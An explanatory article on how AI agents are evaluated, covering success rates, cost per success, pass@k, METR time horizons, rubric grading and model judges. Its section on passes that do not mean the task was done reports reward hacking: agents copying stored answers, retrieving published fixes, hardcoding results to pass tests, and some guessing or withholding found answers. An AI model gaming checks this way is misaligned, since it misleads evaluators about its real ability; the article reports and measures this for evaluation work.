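# Evaluating AI agents on four axes: task performance, resource efficiency, robustness and interpretability

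## What an agent evaluation measures, and why one score is not enough

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, over several steps, to complete a task. Most of these actions are tool calls. The model searches a database, runs a program, edits a file or issues a refund, reads the result, and then chooses its next action. Long before language models, computer scientists used the word "agent" for anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl and three colleagues at Princeton University, notes that even a thermostat fits this definition. The paper instead treats being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more complex its environment, the less supervision it needs, and the more its language model, rather than a fixed program, determines what happens next.

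Researchers evaluate an agent on a benchmark, a set of tasks that each have a check. The usual score is the success rate, the share of attempts that pass the check, which many papers call accuracy. It measures task performance, which is one of several axes, or properties that evaluators measure and report on separate scales. Resource efficiency covers the money, time and tokens the agent uses (tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write, and that providers bill for). Robustness is how much of its performance the agent keeps when someone repeats the task or changes the conditions. Interpretability is how well a person can understand what the agent did and why.

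### One task, from instruction to grade

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes 555 tasks from customer service and related office work, all using synthetic records. One example is a checkout for $15.50.

The attempt begins in the harness, the software that runs agents on benchmark tasks, records what they do and scores them. The harness resets the business records to a fixed starting state and gives a private instruction to a second language model, which plays the customer. This simulated customer sees only the agent's replies, not the tool calls or the records, so, much like a real customer, it cannot check whether the agent has done what it claims.

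The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control code around the model. In the scaffold that Banerjee and colleagues used, the model first sorts each customer message into one capability, such as transfers or checkout in the payments tasks, and then receives only the instructions and tools for that capability. It reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, and it can repeat this loop up to ten times before it replies. The conversation ends when the simulated customer signals that it has finished, or after 30 turns or 20 minutes. A run is one attempt, from instruction to final result; many papers call it a "rollout". The trace is the record of the run, including its messages, reasoning text, tool calls and tool results.

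Each run is then graded against its task's own list of checks, and it counts as a success only if it passes all of them. For the checkout, the language model that graded the replies found nothing wrong, and the agent had made all the required tool calls in the right order. But it had checked out twice. One purchase should have left 155 loyalty points, ten for each dollar, and the account held 310, so the run failed the check on the final records and counted as a failure. Anyone grading only the conversation, or only the list of required calls, would have recorded a success. Among 6,432 runs on tasks with a check on the reply, Banerjee and colleagues counted 650 in which the reply passed but the run failed.

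The resulting score depends on the model, the scaffold and the test environment. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven benchmarks into one common scaffold, or harness, and compared the results with the published ones. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, GPT-4o had originally scored 61.2% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 20.0%. In the common scaffold, GPT-4o scored 28.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 55.7%. Both models are now old, but the reversal is large. Zhu and colleagues read the traces and attributed it mainly to how each model wrote its tool calls.

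### What equal success rates can hide

Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks like the checkout, running each task ten times, and each agent succeeds in 80 of its 100 runs. The two agents are equal on the usual score.

Agents with the same success rate may still differ in cost. In tests by Banerjee and colleagues, three systems each passed 451 of the 555 tasks, or 81.26%. At list prices, running the full set cost about $72 with Claude Sonnet 5, $93 with GPT-5.5 and $107 with GPT-5.6 Sol. A fourth system, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed 448 tasks for $4.77. A three-task gap in a single round of testing is too small to mean much. A buyer who looked only at success rates would therefore have had no good reason to prefer any of the four, and could have paid more than twenty times as much as necessary.

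They may also differ in stability. The first agent might fail the same two tasks every time and succeed on the other eight, while the second has an independent 80% chance of success on every task. If each agent attempts every task three times, the first succeeds all three times on 80% of tasks, and the second on about 51% on average (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A company could give the first agent's two bad tasks to a person and trust the agent with the rest, but it couldn't predict which customer would get the double checkout from the second. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of accuracy in general, that it doesn't distinguish an agent that fails predictably from one that fails at random.

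Real agents fall somewhere between. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the leader on the customer-service benchmark, passed an average of 85.53% of tasks over three rounds and passed 78.20% of tasks in all three. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would have been about 63%, so its failures do cluster on particular tasks. However, the tasks it fails also vary between rounds. It passed 480 tasks in the second round and 480 in the third, but 15 tasks went from pass to fail and another 15 from fail to pass.

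The third difference is how well a reader can explain an agent's behavior from its trace. Any complete trace of the failed run shows that the agent called checkout twice, but it may not show why. Perhaps the agent mistook a slow response for a failure, or read the customer's "yes" as a new order. If one agent writes a line of reasoning before each call, a reader can form an explanation and test it against the tool results, whereas a reader who sees only the other agent's calls has to guess. The written reasoning may still misreport what caused the call. Neither the success rate nor the cost of the runs measures this difference.

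### From HELM to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Researchers reported several metrics side by side for language models before they did so for agents. Percy Liang and colleagues introduced HELM in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). They observed that most earlier benchmarks focused on accuracy, with other qualities measured on separate datasets or not at all. They tested 30 prominent models under common conditions on accuracy, calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency, which made it possible to study the trade-offs between these metrics.

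HELM tested models that answer a prompt with text. In *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) compare that to testing an engine, and agent evaluation to testing the whole car under various driving conditions. An agent takes many steps, and it can become more accurate by taking more of them. *AI Agents That Matter* objects to ranking agents by accuracy alone mainly for this reason. Language models are partly random, so calling one several times can raise the success rate. The Princeton group behind the paper ran each agent five times on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and found that simple baselines using repeated calls outperformed elaborate agent designs and cost much less. On a leaderboard that didn't list costs, the elaborate designs would have looked like an advance, even though a few repeated calls could match them.

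Much the same group then built the infrastructure they had found lacking. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness that accepts any agent exposing one simple Python function, spreads its runs over hundreds of virtual machines, and logs every model call with its tokens and price. The group used it for 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or a little under $2 each, and used roughly 115,000 tokens each. On several benchmarks they compared more than one scaffold, since scaffolds change both accuracy and cost. They also used a language model to search the traces from four of the benchmarks for behaviour that the scores had missed, and found agents that looked for the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task.

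### Which axes the frameworks name

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) reports accuracy and cost. Its *Key Findings* describes a companion dashboard that adds consistency, predictability, robustness, safety and abstention, building on the twelve reliability metrics of Rabanser and colleagues. Companies that deploy agents have drawn up their own lists. CLASSic, from the software firm Aisera, stands for cost, latency, accuracy, security and stability. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) adopt it in their survey of the field, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehta (2025) proposes CLEAR, which stands for cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability.

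*Beyond Task Completion* (Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) instead divides evaluation into four pillars, which are the language model, its memory, its tools and its environment. These are parts of an agent and its setting rather than properties of its behaviour, but the division does reveal failures that a success rate misses. In one scenario, an agent had to close a publicly exposed storage folder. It completed the task in all three runs, but in only one did it diagnose before acting, as the procedure required. Three runs are very few, but they are enough to show that an agent can complete a task without following the required procedure.

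| Framework | Task performance | Resource efficiency | Robustness, including consistency | Interpretability | Other axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL | Accuracy | Dollar and token cost | None | No score; a model searches some traces | None |
| HAL reliability dashboard | Accuracy, for comparison | Only how much spending varies between runs | Consistency, robustness | None | Predictability, safety, abstention |
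| UniACE | Task completion | Steps, tokens, elapsed time | None | Partial: causes of failed runs | Optional additions such as safety |
| CLASSic | Accuracy | Cost, latency | Stability | None | Security |
| CLEAR | Efficacy | Cost, latency | Reliability | None; left to future work | Assurance |
| Four pillars | Task completion | Cost, tokens and time of each scenario | Recovery from tool errors | Assumes good logs; no score | Policy adherence, memory, guardrails |

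The interpretability column is the emptiest. UniACE comes closest to filling it, because Zhu and colleagues assign every failed run a cause from a fixed list. But language-model classifiers help read the runs, and the resulting count of failure types does not measure how easily a person could have reached the same diagnosis. Akshathala and colleagues argue that good logging makes an agent's decisions more explainable, but acknowledge that they do not measure logging quality. The dashboard's "predictability" measure compares the confidence an agent states with its actual results, so an agent could score well even if its trace were unreadable.

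Newer frameworks still have no category for interpretability. Banerjee and colleagues name four facets, which are outcome, trajectory, operational viability and policy compliance. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) has six families of metrics. Its "oversight" family includes a related measure, the share of deliberately planted defects that a human reviewer catches. But this measures the reviewer's performance, and a reviewer can catch a wrong figure in a credit memo without knowing how the agent came to write it.

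Literature surveys support the same conclusion, though less precisely. Interpretability is not one of the four top-level objectives in Mohammadi and colleagues' taxonomy. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found technical metrics in 83% of them and human-centred metrics, such as trust and usability, in 30%. It grouped explainability with robustness and compliance under safety and governance, a category measured in 53% of the papers. Its figures do not show how many of those papers measured explainability itself.

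### Comparing agents on more than one axis

A single score either ranks two agents or ties them, but with two or more scores, each agent may be better on a different one. Evaluators therefore use Pareto dominance. One agent Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every axis and strictly better on at least one. In symbols, if higher is better on every axis, agent x dominates agent y when xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every axis i and xⱼ > yⱼ for some axis j. The Pareto frontier is the set of agents that no other agent dominates.

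In an invented example, agent A succeeds in 80% of runs at $1.00 a run, B in 74% at $0.20, and C in 72% at $0.50. B dominates C because it succeeds more often and costs less. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A succeeds more often but costs more. So the frontier consists of A and B, and someone who cares only about success rate and cost has no reason to pick C.

A third axis can change that. Suppose C succeeds three times in a row on 70% of tasks, A on 60% and B on 45%. C is now the best agent on one axis, so no other agent dominates it and it joins the frontier. Adding an axis often adds agents to the frontier, and it can remove one only if another agent had exactly matched it on all the earlier axes. The frontier therefore tends to grow as evaluators measure more axes, and with enough of them it may include nearly every agent.

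Published results do not always follow this strict definition. Mehta tested six agents and marked ReAct-GPT-o3, Plan-Execute and Domain-Tuned as Pareto-optimal. Yet Domain-Tuned beats ReAct-GPT-o3 on every column of the results, with 70.3% success against 68.7% and $0.27 a task against $0.31, so ReAct-GPT-o3 cannot be on the frontier. Two agents that Mehta left unmarked, ReAct-GPT4 and Reflexion, should be on it. Reflexion costs $5.12 a task, but it has the highest success rate, 74.1%, so no agent with a lower rate can dominate it. Mehta counts it as dominated by Plan-Execute, whose success rate is 2.2 points lower at about a quarter of the price. Many buyers would prefer Plan-Execute, but that choice depends on how much they value a point of success, which Pareto dominance does not take into account.

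## Task performance: how success is graded

Each of these comparisons begins with a success rate, which depends on the check used to pass or fail each run. Some checks use only the run's result, such as a set of files or a final answer, while others use the whole trace, so two agents can both "succeed" in different senses.

### Tests, records and answers

Most coding benchmarks grade with unit tests, small programs that run the code an agent leaves behind, compare the results with what the task requires, and return a pass or a fail. Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of 66 tasks that agents carry out at a command line, works this way, and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses it in its index of coding agents. Tests can fail valid solutions or pass invalid ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the update from version 4.0 corrected tests that had rejected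 valid solutions. It also moved the agent's code into a separate process with restricted rights during grading, to make it harder for that code to tamper with the result.

Tests also miss whatever their author did not think to check, so code can pass them and still be too clumsy for anyone to want. FrontierCode-AA 2.0, another part of the index, tries to address this by grading 132 changes to open-source projects on whether a maintainer would merge them.

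Customer-service benchmarks often compare the final records with a target. As Zhu and colleagues describe, the harness creates this target by replaying a reference sequence of tool calls from the same starting state and saving the result. An agent passes this check if its run ends in that state, whatever route it took. The comparison takes little effort and needs no judgment, but any mistake in the reference carries over into the target. If the person who wrote a task misread the airline's refund policy, an agent that applies the policy correctly will fail. In τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors, so a gap of a few points between two agents on those tasks is hard to interpret, even with many repeated runs.

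A comparison of final states also ignores how the agent got there. *trajectory-judge* (Hadi Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk whose written procedure requires an eligibility check before any refund. If an agent skips the check and the customer happens to be eligible for a full refund, the final state is still correct. Mohammadi also cites earlier work in which state checks passed τ-bench runs that had broken the procedure or returned nothing.

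For questions with a short answer, the harness compares the agent's final answer with a stored one. This is straightforward for a date or a number if the agent knows what form the answer should take. Under the instructions for AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents should return a blank if they cannot find the information. The prompt in Kapoor and colleagues' scaffold instead required them to return an answer anyway and set a separate field to "false". Some models then put their reasons for abstaining in the answer field, which lowered their accuracy. The AssistantBench instructions also prohibit guessing. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer even after finding the information it needed, while some other agents scored higher by guessing from common patterns than they would have by searching as the task required.

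### Rubrics and partial credit

When an output can't be graded with a test or a stored answer, evaluators write a rubric, which is a list of criteria. A model judge, a language model that grades another model's work, then decides whether the output meets each criterion. SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, the remaining part of the Artificial Analysis index, has 124 questions about how a codebase works and 1,306 criteria, about 10.5 per question. The judge, GPT-6 Luna, votes five times on each criterion, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its question.

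Such a rule magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of criteria, independently of one another, about 10% of perfect answers would fail (1 − 0.99^10.5 ≈ 0.10). The wording of the criteria also matters for this reason, and Artificial Analysis reworded 127 of them to make verdicts more consistent.

Under an all-or-nothing rule, an agent that misses one criterion scores zero, the same as an agent that never starts. Partial credit distinguishes the two. In its simplest form, an agent that reaches r of a task's m subgoals scores r/m. This weights all subgoals equally, though they are rarely equally important. For example, an agent that completes the first nine steps of a ten-step booking and then charges the wrong card would score 90%.

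FrontierCode-AA 2.0 divides its criteria into blocking and non-blocking checks. If an attempt fails even one blocking check, it gets zero. Otherwise it gets at least 70%, and the non-blocking checks decide how much of the remaining 30% it earns. The average score therefore combines how often an agent passes every blocking check with how well those attempts do on the non-blocking ones. An agent could average 50% by earning full marks on half of its attempts, or by earning the minimum passing score of 70% on about 71% of them.

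Partial credit can also make work look closer to usable than it is. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research group, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the rubrics. The next month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two newer ones in the title, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

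### Comparison with a professional's work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses human evaluators to grade finished work. It contains 240 freelance projects worth a combined $144,000, collected from 358 freelancers, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Each project includes a client's brief, input files and the work that a paid professional delivered. One brief asks for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The agent receives the brief and the files, and the evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

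When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* listed GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% (38 of the 240 projects). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

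Better models explain only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that developed the index with Scale Labs, also improved the scaffolds for its mid-2026 tests. Each agent had a desktop with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A separate critic agent reviewed each piece of work and sent it back for revision.

The main drawback is the human labor. The Center tried to replace its evaluators with a model judge that opens both versions and inspects them as a client would. It tuned the judge to match the human verdicts on four older models, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3%, and then applied it to two models it had not encountered. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly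 the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

One architecture project shows how such a judge goes wrong. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a crude, untextured 3D model. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have noticed, but operating that kind of software was among the things agents did worst, and the judge had the same weakness.

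### Success rate and pass@k

If an agent makes nᵢ attempts at task i, of which cᵢ pass, its success rate over N tasks is

success rate = (1/N) Σ cᵢ/nᵢ

Artificial Analysis runs each task three times. It scores an attempt as zero if it ends in an error, exceeds the time limit or stops because the model or its provider refuses on safety grounds. Some of the tasks involve finding and exploiting security flaws, so refusals can account for part of a low score. Artificial Analysis publishes the share of attempts that refusals blocked, which is the most that refusals could have lowered an agent's score.

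Another common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. With k = 1 it equals the success rate. To estimate it from n recorded attempts, c of them successful, imagine drawing k attempts at random. The chance of drawing only failures is C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. So for each task

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

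and the benchmark's figure is the average over tasks. If 3 of 10 attempts succeed, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%.

Pass@k can rank the less predictable agent higher. The two invented agents each succeed in 80 of 100 runs, but pass@3 is 80% for the agent that always fails the same two tasks and 99.2% for the agent with an independent 80% chance on every task. Their order reverses under pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Developers with a good test suite can reasonably care about pass@k, because they can use the tests to find the attempt that worked. Pass@k makes little sense for refunds, because the failed attempts have already moved money.

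### The time horizon

A success rate also depends on how hard the tasks are, so 60% on one benchmark may be less impressive than 40% on another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposes a scale based on how long tasks take people. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the agent succeeds at in half of its attempts. The agent usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

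METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the exponent is zero and p is one half. Evaluators who want a stricter standard can read off the 80% horizon, which is h × 2^(−1.39/β). With invented values of h = 8 hours and β = 0.7, it is about two hours.

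An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's earlier set of tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, 2026, added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

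The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon, because long tasks are scarce and people's times on them are often guesses. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them took eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for only five of those. As a result, the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

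In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed more, rising by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 systems to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rates do not fall as projects take people longer. The Center for AI Safety gives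 music transcription as an example of work that a professional can do quickly but the models it tested could not do.

METR's original tasks mostly come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic checks. For its update, METR also tried work that depends on judgment. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that 80% horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This makes METR's estimates a poor guide to how long a job one can give an agent in the workplace, though it doesn't make them wrong for METR's own tasks, since both the work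 and the measurement differ.

### When a pass does not mean the task was done

An agent can also pass without showing the ability that the task measures, for instance by editing the tests or fetching a published solution. The final files may be exactly what the check requires, so evaluators have to look for this behavior, which researchers call reward hacking, in the trace.

Kapoor and colleagues examined 1,634 traces from three of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmarks. On AssistantBench, they identified eight cases where an agent had found the stored answer, either in a copy of the dataset on the website Hugging Face or in a paper. On two scientific coding benchmarks, CORE-Bench and SciCode, several agents had written plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

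Sometimes the evaluators themselves leaked the answers. The official τ-bench code included a scaffold whose prompt contained worked examples, some of them actual tasks from the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they dropped that scaffold from their results.

They also found that agents can fail in very different ways and get the same score. A web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details while attempting the task, though the difference would matter a great deal to a company deploying them. In the traces, agents took actions that would have been serious in real use, such as booking a flight with the wrong card. Other failures were hardly the agents' fault. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser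 or a missing file.

Later audits found shortcuts on a much larger scale. SWE-bench Pro uses real software bugs that have already been fixed, so the fix may be available online or in the project's version history. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Naman Jain describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding agent. In 63% of the successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its "Max" setting, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Its score dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access.

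Shortcuts can change the order of a leaderboard as well as raise its scores, and they affect Cursor's own model as well as its rivals. When Superconductor, a company with its own coding benchmark, locked the version history, Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 8th place to 16th. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex, had no contaminated runs even before the lock.

Reward hacks can also distort the time horizon. METR counts them as failures, which gave GPT-5.4 a horizon of about 5.7 hours. Counting them as successes gave about 13 hours, according to the news site gentic.news. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that METR later caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested in the same environment.

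Some leaderboards now report the rate of this behavior separately. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* shows, beside each agent's scores, the share of all attempts that would have passed but received a zero for reward hacking. Cursor's 63% is instead a share of successful attempts. If an agent passed 60% of its attempts and 63% of those passes came from retrieved solutions, its rate on the Artificial Analysis scale would be about 38%. Rates for different benchmarks are not comparable either, because the integrity checks differ.

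### How well a model judge reads a trace

To find these cases on Terminal-Bench, Artificial Analysis gives every passing run to a judge built on Claude Sonnet 5. The judge reads each command and response, along with the task, its tests and the reference solution. It allows an agent to read a library's documentation and then write its own solution, but not to copy the answer and reword it. It also doesn't count a run as cheating if the agent searches for the answer, finds nothing and then solves the task.

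Model judges seem to detect cheating well in clear cases. *EvilGenie* (2025), from MIT FutureTech, puts agents in a programming environment where it is easy to cheat and compares ways of catching them. A model judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous. Holding back some tests from the agent, the traditional remedy, improved detection very little.

Mohammadi's measurement, made on a support desk, is more exact because he created the faults himself. He took correct runs from a scripted agent and changed one step in each, for example by removing the eligibility check or adding an invented promise to the reply. He then asked several judges to tell the 300 faulty runs from 100 clean ones. Because a judge that flags every run would catch every fault, he also reports paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share it flags among the clean runs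 they came from.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, reads request and reply | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Same model, checks every step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| Same model, checks every step, majority of three votes | 84% | 1% | +0.81 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, checks every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge that read only the request and reply was given the same text as for the clean runs. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault, but it flagged the clean runs just as often. When the same model checked every step, it caught all of these faults.

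Even with the whole trace, that judge usually missed three of the four invented promises. It flagged one every time, but the other three only once in 42 runs. The instructions also affected detection. When Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked only about the reply, its paired discrimination on faults that left the reply unchanged fell from +1.00 to +0.69.

The judges were small models, so stronger ones may do better. The faults were planted, and an agent's own mistakes may be harder to recognize. The judge in the table with no false alarms in 100 clean runs could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, only about 55% of the runs it flagged would be faulty. METR has several people review each run that its automatic checks flag before it changes a score. NIST, the US standards institute, also used human review to confirm every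 case of successful cheating it reported, but warns that its transcript tool may have missed others.

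## Resource efficiency: counting tokens, money, time and steps

Every attempt costs money and takes time, whether or not it passes. Much of the cost is for tokens, which providers count and report with each response. Input tokens are everything the model reads in a call, including the instructions, the task and the trace so far. Output tokens are everything it writes, including its reasoning and tool calls.

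The scaffold normally resends the whole history with every call, since the model retains nothing between calls. To avoid processing the same text repeatedly, providers cache the results for a limited time. They charge much less for input tokens read from the cache, and some, including Anthropic, charge extra for writing to it.

Logs from different providers count these types differently. *TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Codex includes cached tokens in its input count and Claude Code doesn't, so adding cached tokens to both counts Codex's twice. Reasoning tokens can be counted twice in the same way, because they are usually already part of the output count. *Think or Remember* (2026), which adds up the charges for 1,598 model calls, therefore counts reasoning tokens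 only once. Its total also includes the calls that led to failed tasks.

The harness can also count model calls, tool calls and steps, and calculate elapsed time from the timestamps. A step is one pass through the agent's loop, in which the model responds and the scaffold carries out any tool calls. Step counts depend on the scaffold. Three tool calls count as one step if the scaffold lets the model make them all at once, but as three steps if it allows only one call per step.

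The harness does not record the time people later spend reviewing and correcting the work. Liu and Li (2026) surveyed the field in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* and found no study that measured an agent's cost, its reliability and the human effort involved under matched conditions.

### The cost of one run

Suppose that on call j the model reads uⱼ uncached and rⱼ cached input tokens and writes oⱼ output tokens, at prices pᵤ, pᵣ and pₒ. Then

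cost of a run = Σⱼ (pᵤuⱼ + pᵣrⱼ + pₒoⱼ) + tool fees + environment costs

Tool fees include charges for web searches, and environment costs include virtual machine rental. If the provider charges for writing to the cache, the sum should include that charge as a fourth term.

In a hypothetical run, an agent makes 20 model calls, the first with 10,000 tokens of input. The model writes 500 tokens per call and each tool result adds another 1,500, so the input grows by 2,000 tokens with each call. The last call has 48,000 tokens of input, and the whole run uses 580,000. In this example, uncached input costs $4 per million tokens, cached input $0.40 and output $20. The agent also makes ten web searches at half a cent each.

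| | Tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input the model reads for the first time | 48,000 | $0.19 | $0.19 |
| Input it reads again | 532,000 | $2.13 | $0.21 |
| Output | 10,000 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Web searches | – | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Total | | $2.57 | $0.65 |

Caching cuts the bill by about three quarters. A 25% surcharge on writing to the cache would add back about five cents. The length of the run matters even more than it appears from the table, because the model rereads everything that came before on each extra call. Doubling the run from 20 calls to 40 would more than triple the tokens read, to 1.96 million.

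Real coding sessions are even more lopsided. In the *TraceLab* data, the median model call read about 119,000 cached tokens and 875 new ones, and wrote 214. Cached input cost roughly a tenth as much per token as fresh input, yet it made up 59.5% of the total cost at list prices, while output made up 11.2%. When a model answers a single question, by contrast, *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning tokens dominated the cost of most runs, with a median share of 94.7%. Shortening the reasoning can therefore save a much larger share of the cost on a question-answering benchmark than on a long coding task.

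Caches also expire. The *TraceLab* sessions drew 95.7% of their input from the cache, but because of cache misses, providers still processed 3.8 times as many tokens as were new. Most misses came after the user paused to read, think or type. A benchmark without such pauses may therefore make an agent look cheaper than it would be in everyday use.

Companies that run a model on their own hardware pay no price per token. To price a run of such a model, *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how many tokens per second the model reads and writes on one Nvidia H200 chip. It uses those speeds to convert the run's tokens into chip time, which it prices at the chip's rental rate of $3.49 an hour in July 2026. It then adds the charges for any outside models that the agent calls as tools.

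### Cost per success

An agent that costs less per run may also fail more often. The simplest correction is to divide the average cost of an attempt, c, by the success rate, p:

cost per success = c / p

The average cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. An agent that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time costs $1.67 per success, while one that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $2.50. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula from repeated attempts. If each attempt costs c and has the same independent chance p of success, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average and so costs c/p on average.

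This assumes that somebody notices every failure at no cost. A test suite comes close to that for some coding tasks, but many other tasks need a person to check the work. If checking costs h per attempt, cost per success becomes (c + h)/p. At h = $2, both agents cost $5.00 per success. At h = $5, the first costs $10.00 and the second $8.75, even though the second was 50% more expensive before we included checking.

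If nobody checks the work, failures get delivered. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) handles this case by pricing each error and each minute of waiting. For the two agents, with one attempt per task and an error price of e, the expected cost is $1 + 0.4e for the first and $2 + 0.2e for the second, so the second is cheaper whenever an error costs more than $5. In tests on difficult mathematics questions, with waiting priced at up to $5 a minute, reasoning models were generally better once an error cost more than $10. At $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $100. The method also applies to agents, but these thresholds won't carry over because the tests used language models from 2025 answering single questions.

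The independence assumption fails too. Suppose an agent charges $1 an attempt and succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 30% on the other half. Its overall success rate is 60%, which gives a cost of $1.67 per success. But a user who retries every task until it succeeds will pay an average of $1.11 for the easy ones and $3.33 for the hard ones, or $2.22 overall. If the agent can never do some of the tasks, retrying them will add to the bill without ever producing a success. The $1.67 is still correct as total spending divided by the number of successes, but it isn't the price of getting a given task done.

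Erol and colleagues avoid part of this problem by calculating the figure separately for each task. The figure is infinite when the success rate is zero, so they cap it at what a human expert would charge for the same task. The cap is somewhat generous to the agent, because a buyer may not know in advance which tasks to give to the expert.

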